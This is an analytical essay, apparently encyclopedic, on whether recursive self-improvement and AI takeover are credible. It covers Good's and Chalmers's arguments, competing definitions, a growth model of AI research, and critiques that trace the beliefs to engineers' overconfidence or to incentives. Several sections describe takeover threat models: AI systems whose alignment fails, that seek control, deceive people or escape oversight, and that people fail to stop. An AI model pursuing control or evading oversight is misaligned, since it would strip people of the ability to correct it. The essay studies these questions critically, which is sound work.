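# The epistemic standing of arguments for recursive self-improvement and AI takeover

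## What is claimed, and two ways of criticising it

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help make better AI systems, which then contribute more to making the next ones. Some people expect this to lead to an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability far past human level. Some also fear an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. Both ideas go back to the 1950s, and for decades they circulated mainly in science fiction, on internet forums and among a few academics. By 2026 AI companies were openly working towards RSI. OpenAI counts it among its research aims and admits that it does not know how to achieve the full version safely, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

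A proponent of RSI or of takeover thinks it is a serious near-term prospect, and a sceptic doubts that it is. The same person can be a proponent of RSI and a sceptic about takeover, so it matters which claim an argument supports.

### Good's argument and its modern form

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the classic argument for an explosion in a few sentences. They break down into these steps:

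1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

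Good did not explain why each machine should be able to improve on itself, but the philosopher David Chalmers gave a reason in *The Singularity* (2010). If people build a machine that designs machines better than they do, it can design one better than anything people can build, and so better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, but only if gains in intelligence keep bringing proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers called this assumption the proportionality thesis and thought it perhaps the most promising place to attack the argument. He imagined a 10 per cent gain in intelligence leading to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Each machine would be better than the last, but intelligence would level off about 21 per cent above its starting point.

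In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and seven other economists (2026) object to Good's "unquestionably" on similar grounds. Improvements may get harder to find, or the loop may hit a bottleneck, an input whose scarcity limits progress however plentiful the other inputs are. That input could be data or compute (the computing power that laboratories use to train AI models, run them and test research ideas).

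People who quote Good often leave out his proviso about docility; Chalmers, for example, ends the quotation just before it. Good opens his paper by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he mentions only as "the opposite possibility" that the human race would become redundant. He thought the explosion was nearly certain but left open whether the machine could be controlled.

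Good's argument began with a machine that already outclasses everyone at everything, whereas current versions begin with AI systems that do part of the work of an AI laboratory. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark divide that work into engineering and research in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Engineering means writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. They report that Claude already writes most of the company's code and can match skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but still falls well short of them in choosing goals.

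According to the argument, each task that AI takes over lets the laboratory build the next model sooner or make it better, and that model then takes over more tasks. If the gain from each round outweighs the growing difficulty of finding further improvements, progress keeps speeding up even when outside inputs, such as staff and compute, do not grow. Economists call this self-sustaining acceleration, and if it went on long enough, it would produce an intelligence explosion.

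Thousands of copies of a competent AI might be enough for recursive self-improvement, so no single system has to be a genius. But the conclusion then depends on many facts about laboratories, such as how much faster programming helps when experiments take as long as before. At Anthropic, for example, human code review has already become the new bottleneck as Claude has produced more code.

### What people mean by RSI

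Whether RSI has begun depends heavily on who is using the term. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected sixty years of vocabulary and found that most terms never caught on beyond the publication that coined them. "Recursive self-improvement" did catch on, with several meanings. Whitfill and Cunningham, researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sorted some of the current ones. Adding a distinction of Clark's gives roughly four:

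- Any feedback from AI to better AI. Whitfill and Cunningham attribute this usage to Elon Musk and to Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, among others.
- A compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI laboratories, which Clark calls the "prosaic" version.
- Growth that feeds on itself and accelerates. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, requires a closed loop in which each generation yields bigger improvements than the one before and friction does not eat up the gains.
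- Full autonomy, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. This is the "maximalist" version, and Anthropic means it when it writes "We are not there yet".

Acceleration and autonomy are different measures. A laboratory without people could still progress slowly if each improvement were much harder to find than the last, and a laboratory full of people could accelerate if AI made them productive enough. Fast progress also does not prove that feedback is causing it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which progress can be rapid without self-amplification, and self-amplification can begin before anyone can see progress speeding up.

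RSI also has an older, narrower sense. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, recalls that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the phrase, had in mind a single AI rewriting the algorithm it runs on. Today's models have no special insight into their own workings, so automated research may look more like one opaque system adjusting another. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, use a related distinction from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy between "weak" RSI, which improves performance within a fixed framework, and "strong" RSI, which improves the ability to improve. They class nearly all current systems as weak.

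Two academics in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) show how definitions alone can lead people to different conclusions. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says that a kind of RSI has been going on for years, since people use one generation of models to write code for the next. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, uses the term for a system that designs its next version, then the one after that, and he says the companies are getting closer to it. RSI has begun by Thickstun's definition but not yet by Aguirre's, though both accept that models help to build their successors and neither describes a model that already does it alone. They may well disagree about how near AI is to large creative leaps in research, but arguing over whether RSI has begun would not address that question.

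The broad sense is the safest default, because the stronger ideas have their own names. Even "intelligence explosion" has more than one meaning, though. Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean that capabilities become infinite in finite time. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) uses it to mean only that intelligence rises rapidly far beyond human level. The hopes and fears about an explosion depend only on this weaker claim.

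### Why takeover is a further claim

An intelligence explosion would not necessarily lead to an AI takeover. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) describes the "singularity hypothesis" as ending in a break in history, after which humanity's fate depends largely on how people interact with artificial agents, and those interactions could go well or badly.

RSI could occur without a takeover in several ways. The loop might stall. It might also raise only narrow abilities. Cunningham and colleagues model a case in which AI systems get ever better at improving algorithms while the abilities that matter to the wider economy lag behind. Chalmers argues more generally that an explosion in one capacity increases another only to the extent that the two are correlated, and he gives the capacity to take over the world as an example. Or AI systems might become vastly capable in all areas and still do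 what people want. Anthropic lists this as a possible outcome of full RSI. In another outcome it lists, today's rare departures from intended behaviour compound from model to model until people lose control.

Hutter also distinguishes explosions by how much matter they use. In an "inward" explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes more and more efficient computers, and people outside can watch unharmed but without understanding what they see. In an "outward" explosion, the computers take up more and more matter, and people have to compete with them for resources.

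Takeover without RSI is just as conceivable. People could build dangerously capable systems through their own research and larger computers, with little design help from AI, and then put those systems in charge of armies, companies or power grids. The fear of takeover is older than Good's argument. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes Alan Turing writing in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. Turing expected such machines to learn and improve, but the specific mechanism of an intelligence explosion came from Good in 1959.

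The argument from recursive self-improvement (RSI) to AI takeover needs several more premises. Self-improvement must go far enough to produce abilities that confer power, not just skill at AI research. Alignment, the work of making a system's goals and conduct match what its makers or users intend, must fail. The resulting systems must seek control, and people, with whatever other AI systems are on their side, must fail to stop them or to regain control.

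RSI still affects the risk, if only because fast progress leaves less time to find and fix mistakes. The kind of RSI may matter too. Lermen suggests that an AI with a clear view of its own workings could carry its goals over intact when it rewrites itself, whereas AI researchers building successors that they do not understand would face the alignment problem themselves, with goals drifting a little further each generation. (Lermen expects people to lose control in either case.)

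Probability theory gives the relation between the claims exactly, with the upright bar meaning "given":

P(takeover) = P(explosion) × P(takeover | explosion) + P(no explosion) × P(takeover | no explosion)

A good argument against an intelligence explosion weakens the case for AI takeover but does not refute it, because takeover could happen without an explosion. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of takeover is 30 per cent if there is an explosion and 10 per cent if there is not. Someone who lowers their estimate of the chance of an explosion from 50 per cent to 10 per cent should then lower their estimate of the chance of takeover from 20 per cent to 12 per cent.

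### Disputing the belief and explaining it

Some critics reply with technical arguments, which concern how AI, research or society works. Lambert, for example, accepts that AI is transforming research jobs and expects rapid progress in the short run. But he thinks ten thousand AI agents in a data centre would keep sampling similar ideas while they waited for the same few people and the same slow experiments, so progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight. This is an argument against acceleration, and it does not address most of the takeover question.

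Researchers in the field seem to divide at about the same point. The Attack Surface, a newsletter, describes interviews with researchers who accept that AI can improve AI development but disagree about whether the improvements compound into a runaway process. Of the 21 who clearly addressed the question, 12 expected current trends to continue until AI matches the labour of human AI researchers. Chalmers set out his argument as premises partly for technical critics, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion can see which premise to deny and what denying it would commit them to.

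Other critics explain why people believe in RSI or takeover, without disputing any particular premise. Some explanations are psychological. In The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni calls the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex". Others are cultural. According to the overconfidence explanation, people hold these beliefs because engineering gives them an inflated sense of what anyone can understand, build and control, which they extend from software to the rest of the world. Still others appeal to interests. A company that sells AI stands to gain if investors and customers think its products will soon build their own successors, and *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the sudden spread of the term "RSI" on social media to Anthropic's report on its own engineers' productivity.

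An explanation of why someone holds a belief can be correct even if the belief is true. Nervousness may explain why someone thinks they smell smoke, and there may still be smoke. Beliefs on both sides of the AI debate can be explained this way. The New Yorker observes that the people who say AI is not a problem tend to work in AI, and Chalmers suspects that academics neglected the singularity because the idea seemed so speculative. An explanation counts against a belief only if it is developed into a debunking argument, which concludes that the belief is unjustified because it came from a process that does not track the truth.

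The epistemic standing of a belief is the support it has from direct evidence, from argument, and from the reliability of the people who hold it. Direct evidence for recursive self-improvement includes measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research. For takeover, it includes how AI systems behave when they can deceive people or escape their control. Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion or a takeover, so the case for each depends heavily on argument. Reliability matters most to people who cannot check the arguments themselves and have to decide whose judgement to trust.

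Technical criticism addresses the evidence and arguments for a belief, while an explanation of why people hold the belief concerns how reliable those people are. Someone could accept the overconfidence explanation and still find the case for recursive self-improvement sound, or reject the explanation and find the case weak. They might also reach a different conclusion about AI takeover, since a laboratory's productivity figures are little evidence of what AI systems would do with power.

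Can AI research done by AI systems keep accelerating, or will diminishing returns and bottlenecks stop the acceleration? Would far more capable systems seek control, and could they get it? Do people expect accelerating self-improvement or AI takeover because engineers are overconfident, and would that be a reason to doubt these predictions? What have measurements inside AI laboratories shown so far, and have the proponents' or the sceptics' forecasts been more accurate?

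## The view that the belief comes from engineers' overconfidence

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, gave the best description of how programming can inflate a person's sense of power. He published it as an essay in Partisan Review in 1975 and reused it a year later in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. The strongest case for the overconfidence explanation would start with his account, because he proposed a mechanism, while later critics often offer little more than an insult.

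### Weizenbaum's compulsive programmer

Weizenbaum (1975), in *Science and the Compulsive Programmer*, called the programmer the "lawgiver" of a universe that the programmer has made, where the laws of nature do not apply. He pointed out that people can simulate a machine whose signals travel faster than light, though nobody could build one. They can write worlds with a different law of gravity, or economies in which prices rise as goods become plentiful, and the computer will follow those laws exactly. He wrote that no emperor ever had such obedient troops, and that it would be astonishing if that kind of power did not corrupt.

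Engineers have more reason for humility than programmers. When a device fails, its designer may be missing some fact about nature, and often cannot tell whether the design needs one more fix or could never have worked. In the Partisan Review essay, Weizenbaum compared a failed program to a bad move in chess, which cannot be blamed on any fact outside the game. He concluded that the computer challenges the programmer's "power, not his knowledge", because the fault lies somewhere in the program and the programmer can presumably find and fix it.

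Most programmers come through this unharmed, since they want to solve a problem and are content to leave the machine once they have. Compulsive programmers want contact with the machine itself. Weizenbaum linked this compulsion to fantasies of omnipotence. He argued that people who believe they are all-powerful cannot rest because they have to keep testing the belief by exerting control. He compared compulsive programmers to compulsive gamblers, who are certain they will win and blame each loss on forgetting some rule of luck. The programmers have better grounds for certainty, because they made the world they are trying to control. But they then come to see life as a program on an enormous computer, and expect programming terms to explain all of it.

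Weizenbaum's compulsive programmer also likes vast projects with vague goals. His examples included a new language for communicating with computers, a general system that could learn any board game, and a system to help experts write "super-systems", which he called a favourite. The programmer is convinced that such a project requires knowledge only of computers, and often drops it when it would mean learning about something else. RSI resembles an ambitious version of the last example, since it involves a program that makes better programs. Part of its appeal may be that a programmer can imagine the whole process without knowing about anything but computers.

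Weizenbaum's portrait also contains a hint of AI takeover. In it, compulsive programmers build large systems without any theory of the whole and patch each part as it fails, until they can discover only by experiment how the parts affect one another. Weizenbaum wrote that the programmer is most excited while hunting for a stubborn error, when the system gives "every evidence of having taken on a life of its own" and of having slipped from control.

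Weizenbaum was describing hackers of the 1970s, so applying his account to RSI or takeover is an interpretation. He based the account on what he had seen at computer centres. He was sure that people at computing installations all over the world would recognise the type, but he gave no figure for how common it was. He also granted that not all hackers were compulsive, and that few of the sophisticated computer systems of the day would have existed without them. But he meant the portrait to apply more widely, and saw a continuum running from the compulsive programmer to scientists and technologists in general.

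Weizenbaum's description of the programmer fits today's AI research only loosely. His programmer writes every law of the universe he creates, whereas a large language model's workings develop during training, and its developers cannot simply look them up. The description fits Yudkowsky's original idea of a single AI rewriting its own algorithm better than it fits a laboratory that automates its experiments.

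This explanation fits the belief in AI takeover even less well, because believing that people could not control what they had built is, on its face, the opposite of feeling mastery. A critic who traces the belief to fantasies of omnipotence has to add that the believer, having felt all-powerful inside the computer, imagines a machine that is all-powerful outside it. That may happen, but Weizenbaum did not say so, and the programmer he described always expects to regain control.

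### Four charges under one name

"Overconfidence" covers at least four different charges, and critics slide between them. Each threatens different premises.

| The charge against engineers | What it would undermine in the case for RSI | What it would undermine in the case for takeover |
|---|---|---|
| They overrate their grasp of their own artefacts | The premise that researchers, human or AI, can keep finding improvements | Very little; it makes a failure of alignment more likely |
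| They carry success in code over to the physical and social world | The premise that faster programming speeds up the whole loop, including chips and slow experiments | The premise that skill at AI research brings skill at strategy, persuasion or making weapons |
| They overrate intelligence as a means to power | Nothing | The premise that people would fail to stop a cleverer opponent |
| They enjoy the role of saviour | No premise, though it is a reason to trust believers' judgement less | No premise, for the same reason |

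The criticism that engineers do not understand their own artefacts can support part of the takeover argument. If it is true, anyone who plans to let AI improve AI should expect surprises and stalls, but also systems that behave in ways their makers never intended, which is one of the argument's premises. Weizenbaum's example of a hacker patching a program that nobody understands illustrates both vanity and failed alignment.

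Overrating intelligence is a separate mistake from overrating code. Someone could accept that AI will rapidly design its own successors and still think that the people who run the power stations would defeat them. The saviour charge is about the believer's feelings, so it cannot bear directly on any premise.

### The charge in its current forms

The computer scientist Cal Newport gives a historical explanation in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* He begins in the early 2000s, when several overlapping tech subcultures took up hyper-rational thinking as a way to improve themselves or the world. One branch worried about threats to human survival. Its members reasoned from expected value, multiplying how bad an event would be by how likely it is, so that even a very unlikely catastrophe can justify spending a lot of money now. Rogue AI became one of their big topics, and Yudkowsky,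 the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others worked out in detail what could go wrong if a machine became clever enough.

All of this was about what would happen if superintelligence were built. Newport thinks that in the excitement after ChatGPT came out, people who had spent years on the consequences of superintelligence began to assume it would arrive. In his account, they could not resist the idea that events had proved them right, and they came to see themselves as "quite literally the potential saviors of humanity".

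Newport also complains that Yudkowsky, in a long interview about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, never explained how people would come to build superintelligence. He compares this to a speaker at a bioethics conference spending an hour on the best fences for a cloned tyrannosaur, when the audience would want to know why anyone expects to clone one. According to Newport, nearly all rationalists who are pressed on how superintelligence would be built fall back on RSI, arguing that once people make an AI slightly smarter than themselves, it will do the rest. He calls this a sleight of hand. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale*, written after several Anthropic employees had warned in public that AI could kill billions of people, he calls it "a rhetorical crutch".

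That objection is fair to Good's argument, which leaves out where the first ultraintelligent machine comes from, but less fair to the newer versions, which start from existing AI systems.

Newport's history is plausible but thinly supported. He offers it only "as best I can tell", and he does not describe anyone changing their mind in this way. Some people were saying "when" long before ChatGPT. In *The Singularity Cult*, the science journalist Horgan (2025) recalls a 2008 conference where the inventor Ray Kurzweil showed chart after chart of accelerating technology to prove that the singularity was inevitable.

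Newport may also have misread a quotation he uses as evidence. He quotes Yudkowsky on telling "Johnny-come-lately kids to get off my lawn", and takes it to mean that only the original believers may join the discussion. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, says in a comment on Newport's essay that Yudkowsky meant people who discovered AI recently and assume that if language models cannot reach superintelligence, nothing can.

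Byrnes is an awkward case for Newport because excitement about ChatGPT does not explain his views. He doubts that language models lead to superintelligence and does not expect it within five years, yet he puts the odds of its arriving within twenty at roughly even. He also rewrites the dinosaur story. In his version, tens of thousands of experts are spending billions on cloning a tyrannosaur, and some founders of the field think success could mean human extinction, so a talk about fences would be a very good idea.

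Adam Becker, a writer with a doctorate in astrophysics, examines what believers want. His book *More Everything Forever* (2025) takes on superintelligence, immortality and the settlement of space together. According to Horgan, Becker shows the technology billionaires craving money and power, as the robber barons did, but also more brains, territory and life. Farrell (2025) reports in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* that the book opens with Yudkowsky, whose hopes for humanity include perfect health and immortality.

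In a talk about the book, Becker played a clip of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saying that climate change would not be particularly difficult to address with a really powerful superintelligence. This is a clear example of assuming that success in code carries over to the rest of the world, because cutting emissions takes power stations, money and political agreement as well as clever ideas.

Wishful thinking accounts well for the belief that an intelligence explosion is coming and will be wonderful, but much less well for the belief that everyone will die. People who hope superintelligence will make them immortal should be inclined to think it safe. Yudkowsky has the hopes that Becker describes, yet he expects catastrophe.

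James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, blames a style of reasoning. *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, his December 2025 essay, traces this style to the RAND Corporation, the Cold War think tank whose strategists treated intelligence as pure calculation, apart from culture and politics. He thinks Yudkowsky's circle developed it into "extreme rationalism", a faith that logic could reveal truths about technology and society without data. In his account, Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* then made speculation look like science by sorting possible disasters into tidy categories. Finally, the heads of AI companies presented themselves as reluctant guardians, the only people responsible enough to build the technology they were warning about. O'Sullivan concedes that the abstract work clarified questions of control and long-term risk that later informed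 more grounded policy discussions.

O'Sullivan's account begins with sincere people who trusted logic too much. When he reaches OpenAI, he says it is all about profit, which is a different explanation. His main evidence is the week in November 2023 when OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Altman over his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman came back. The episode is good evidence of who held power at OpenAI, but we can learn little from it about whether anyone there believed in superintelligence.

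### What 81 papers leave out

The most systematic evidence for the overconfidence explanation comes from *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil 2026), which examines what academic papers on existential risk from AI take for granted. On 27 September 2024 the three researchers searched Scopus and Web of Science for work on AI that mentioned existential or catastrophic risk or human extinction, or that used terms such as "rogue AI". They found 233 items, which fell to 188 after they removed duplicates and 110 after they reviewed the abstracts. At least two of them then read each remaining paper with a shared coding sheet, and they excluded another 29 that did not meet their criteria, leaving 81.

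Many of these papers define AI by abilities that come from engineering and information processing, such as planning and reasoning speed, and then describe human beings in the same terms. Many also attach dates or probabilities to the arrival of dangerous AI, which Bareis and colleagues think makes guesses look precise. Almost none discuss the material, economic or political conditions of AI development, such as access to chips, investment and server farms. They describe AI as continually getting more capable inside what the reviewers call "a closed, formalized world".

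Weizenbaum could have written that phrase, and the finding is the best support for the charge that believers treat the world as if it were code. It bears mainly on RSI, because self-improvement can accelerate forever on paper if chips and electricity never run short. On takeover, the review found that a considerable share of the papers define uncontrollable AI by consciousness, sentience or autonomy, and that many of them simply assume machines will acquire such states. But the argument for takeover depends on systems pursuing goals competently, not on their being conscious.

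The review is weaker evidence about engineers than it looks. The reviewers studied texts, not people, and they mostly report their findings as "many" or "almost no" papers, without counts. They say that most of the discussion comes from computer scientists and engineers, yet several of the writers they discuss, including Leonard Dung, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, are philosophers. Thorstad, a critic of the singularity hypothesis whose paper is among the 81, is also a philosopher.

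Bareis and colleagues admit that the two databases do not cover every scientific view. They also note an earlier finding that blogs, books and other work without peer review dominate the debate, and their search excluded all of it. The search also predates the 2026 work in which economists working with Cunningham put shortages of compute and data at the centre of their models, so the gap has begun to close. Showing that a paper ignores chips does not settle whether a shortage of chips would stop the self-improvement loop, which still has to be calculated.

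### The opposite diagnosis

Bryan Cantrill, who co-founded Oxide, a company that designs servers and their software, thinks people who fear AI have done too little engineering. In *Intelligence is not Enough* (2023), a talk to other software people, he attributed the fascination with intelligence to people "who don't get outside" and who should do more with their hands.

Cantrill's argument addresses AI takeover, specifically the claim that AI would cause human extinction. He says that believers who describe concretely how AI would kill everyone usually have it seize nuclear weapons, invent a new bioweapon or develop molecular nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom). He leaves nuclear weapons to the people who have long worried about them and considers the other two, which would require the AI to engineer something new in the physical world. To answer whether intelligence alone is enough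 for engineering, he draws on his experience with a project that he considers much easier than either weapon.

Oxide's new computer failed again and again, and each failure could have finished it. Cantrill's slides set out five:

- The main processor would not start. It waited 1.25 seconds, gave up and began its power-on sequence again. The power looked fine, and making it better changed nothing. After several weeks the team found that a voltage regulator was setting the right voltage but never sending the message to confirm it. The chip maker's own testing tool did not check for that message.
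- A network chip would not start either, though every signal was within its specification. Engineers took a working card and tried to break it, part by part, until they discovered that one resistor in their own design had to be 499 ohms and not 1,000.
- Some of the network chip's connections came up on one start and failed on the next. The chip turned out to need a second reset signal. Older firmware had always sent two.
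- A revised circuit board had no working data link to its drives, although the design had barely changed. Someone had loaded the wrong reel of parts into the assembly machine, which had fitted a different logic gate.
- Data became corrupted during installation. The processor was reading ahead through a leftover entry in its memory map, and this sometimes sent data to the wrong place.

Cantrill says the faults tended to appear where one component met another, so nobody could have found them by studying a single part. The documents were sometimes wrong, and the fix was often something that "shouldn't" have worked, so he thinks a hyper-intelligent being would never have suggested it. He credits resilience, teamwork, rigour, optimism and curiosity with saving the company. Computer programs have no will or drive, he says, so they may help engineers but "cannot engineer autonomously".

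A tweet by Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, helped provoke this argument by prompting an earlier podcast, *Okay, Doomer* (Cantrill and Leventhal, 2023), on how hard it is to build the hardware that "doomers" imagine. In *Superintelligent AI vs. Real-World Engineering*, Shapira (2025) went through the later talk at length and rejected its central claim that success in engineering comes from character and teamwork rather than intelligence.

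A proponent can build a good reply from Cantrill's own cases. The engineers usually solved them with a well-chosen test or a careful look. They stripped a working card to see what made it fail, and they added checks to the data to see how far the corruption went. Choosing the most informative test is a large part of what proponents mean by intelligence, which they don't equate with a high exam score.

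A very intelligent machine would not have to believe the manual either. Oxide's engineers stopped believing it as evidence against it accumulated, and a better reasoner might have stopped sooner. People need optimism and resilience because weeks of failure are discouraging. A program that keeps trying and shares its results with its copies may manage without those feelings.

Cantrill is still right that tests take time and that someone has to do physical work such as soldering. The wrong logic gate took about 80 minutes to diagnose, but reworking some 1,200 cards took 96 hours. More intelligence could have shortened the diagnosis, but it might have done little to speed up the rework. His stories therefore show that physical engineering is slow, but they are poor evidence that AI could never do it. That slowness would hold back RSI wherever the loop needs new hardware, and it would give people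 longer to notice an AI that was trying to arm itself.

The stronger claim, that programs cannot engineer by themselves, dates from 2023 and looks much weaker for software now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. Repairing faulty circuit boards is a different task from writing code, but an AI takeover might not require it if people had already put AI systems in charge of important things.

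### Can both diagnoses be true?

Believers can hardly suffer from both too much engineering and too little unless "engineering" means two things. Weizenbaum distinguished the programmer, who makes the laws, from the engineer, who lives under laws that somebody else made and can never see the whole plan. On this view, a career spent entirely in software would give people a feeling of command without the correction that comes from working under laws they didn't make, and Cantrill's misbehaving regulator is the kind of problem that Weizenbaum's programmer never faces.

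This is the strongest form of the overconfidence explanation. If it is right, people who design chips, run wet laboratories or manage factories should be more sceptical about RSI and takeover than people who only write code, even when they know as much about AI. A survey could test this, but Newport, O'Sullivan and Cantrill do not offer one.

Some believers do not fit even the combined version. Training a large AI model is more like Cantrill's work than like lawgiving, because runs fail for reasons that no manual explains and researchers learn what works by trying it. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most distinguished people in the field, are among those who make the strongest claims about AI's dangers and promise. Both spent decades getting hard-to-train neural networks to work. Bostrom, a philosopher, had neither the programmer's habit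 of command nor the hardware engineer's experience of failure, so O'Sullivan has to attribute his belief to an excess of logic.

The sceptics are a problem too. Weizenbaum, Newport and Cantrill all made their careers in computing, so a background in computing cannot by itself be what produces the belief. And a critic who is free to choose between the two diagnoses can never lose. Believers who have built things are drunk on mastery, and believers who have not are naive. To be worth anything, the explanation has to say in advance which sorts of experience lead people astray, and then find more believers among those who have had them. (Proponents make the charge in reverse, against anyone confident of controlling a superintelligence.)

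### Explanations from money and careers

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and founder of several AI ventures, points to self-interest instead. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter to readers of The Batch, he asks why people who know a lot about AI warn of human extinction, and he lists what they stand to gain. Large companies can use the fear to push governments into burdening their competitors, including those that release their models openly. Entrepreneurs can excite investors, since a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a great deal. Alarm is also an easy way to get attention, and it lets a company or a legislator play saviour. New safety laws create customers for anyone who sells help with compliance.

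This is a third kind of explanation, separate from the other two, because it does not require a feeling of mastery. It does not even require belief, since a chief executive could talk about superintelligence purely to raise money.

Ng also describes how sincere people might drift toward stronger claims. Someone makes a mild remark about the dangers of AI, gets praise for it, and makes a stronger one. After a few rounds, they keep going because they want to be consistent with their past statements. This is a better explanation than greed, because it accounts for people who mean what they say. The same process could affect a sceptic with a large, appreciative audience.

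Critics disagree about how much money matters. O'Sullivan thinks it is the whole point. Newport thinks OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public may have encouraged it to run reckless hacking tests, but the more he talks to people connected with the companies, the more he thinks that ideas drive them. In *Dear AI Companies*, he imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames and that it can do nothing while less careful firms exist. He wants to show how absurd the AI companies' warnings are, but the comparison also makes a simple commercial motive hard to believe, since no carmaker would expect such an announcement to sell trucks. Ng would answer that investors are buying power, not safety. That explains talk of RSI, which would give investors a product that improves itself, better than talk of a takeover that would leave them with nothing.

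Incentives can also explain why people build a technology they fear. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares consider the cynical explanation that engineers assume somebody else will build superintelligence if they do not, so they may as well get rich first. They see some truth in this but say that such explanations often oversimplify human psychology.

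If warnings were mainly a way to make money, they should be rare where there is no money to be made. In 1951, when there was no AI industry to invest in, Turing expected that machines would take control, and Yudkowsky's circle was worrying about rogue AI long before ChatGPT. Commercial motives better explain the volume of such talk since 2022 than the origin of the ideas. Ng is wary of applying his own list to individuals. He says people's motives are hard to guess, and he usually leaves them out when he argues about policy.

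## The case that AI research by AI could keep accelerating

Some proponents of recursive self-improvement have turned Good's argument into an equation whose terms anyone can try to measure. They took it from growth economics, where Charles Jones published the original in 1995. His equation helps explain why twentieth-century economies kept growing at about the same rate even as they employed more and more researchers.

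### The growth model

In its AI version, the equation is:

growth rate of A = k × L^λ × A^(−β)

- A is software efficiency. If A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many equally capable AI systems.
- L is research labour, the amount of work going into better software at any one time.
- λ (lambda) is how much research speeds up when more researchers work at once. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1, they partly duplicate one another's work.
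- β (beta) is how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better.
- k is a constant that sets the overall pace.

While people do the research, L grows only as fast as laboratories can hire. Each gain in A makes the next one harder, so progress slows unless L keeps rising. Once AI systems can do all of the research, L no longer depends on hiring. On a fixed stock of computers, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers that a laboratory can run, so L rises in step with A. Putting A in place of L, and letting k absorb the constants, gives:

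growth rate of A = k × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress speeds up without any more people or computers. If λ is smaller than β, progress slows down. Proponents usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, with the threshold at 1.

Suppose λ is 1, compute is fixed, and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one.

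| r | Each doubling compared with the last | First five doublings, in months | Time to a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 3.3 years |
| 1 | the same | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 12, 16.2, 21.7, 29.3, 39.4 | 53 years |

At r = 1, each doubling takes twice as much research as the last, but there are also twice as many AI researchers to do it. The table shows how much depends on r, which nobody knows precisely.

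r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If cumulative effort in a field has doubled every two years and efficiency has doubled every year, r is 2. r is useful because people can estimate it before AI does any research. They hope the ratio will stay roughly the same when machines take over the work.

The model assumes that AI does all the research. If some essential task still requires people, they become the limiting factor and L stops rising in step with A. The result also depends on the kind of improvement the AI researchers make. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares gains in efficiency to population growth, because they add researchers. A laboratory that made its AI systems cleverer but no cheaper to run would have a fixed workforce, which in this model cannot sustain even steady exponential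 growth. Other proponents count a cleverer system as several ordinary ones, which makes acceleration easier to get, but they must then specify how many ordinary systems a cleverer one is worth.

### Estimates of r

The best-known argument that r may exceed 1 is Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson. Eth and Davidson ask what would happen if hardware stayed as it was on the day AI became able to do all of the research. They hold hardware fixed because sceptics often reply to Good that nobody can design and manufacture new chips fast enough for an explosion.

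They expect the AI workforce to be very large from the start. Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a company that has just trained a capable AI researcher can use the same computers to run a great many copies. They think a company could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of a leading 2025 model this way, and they expect the number to reach millions within a few years. But the first systems to match human experts might be very inefficient. If a system needs thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

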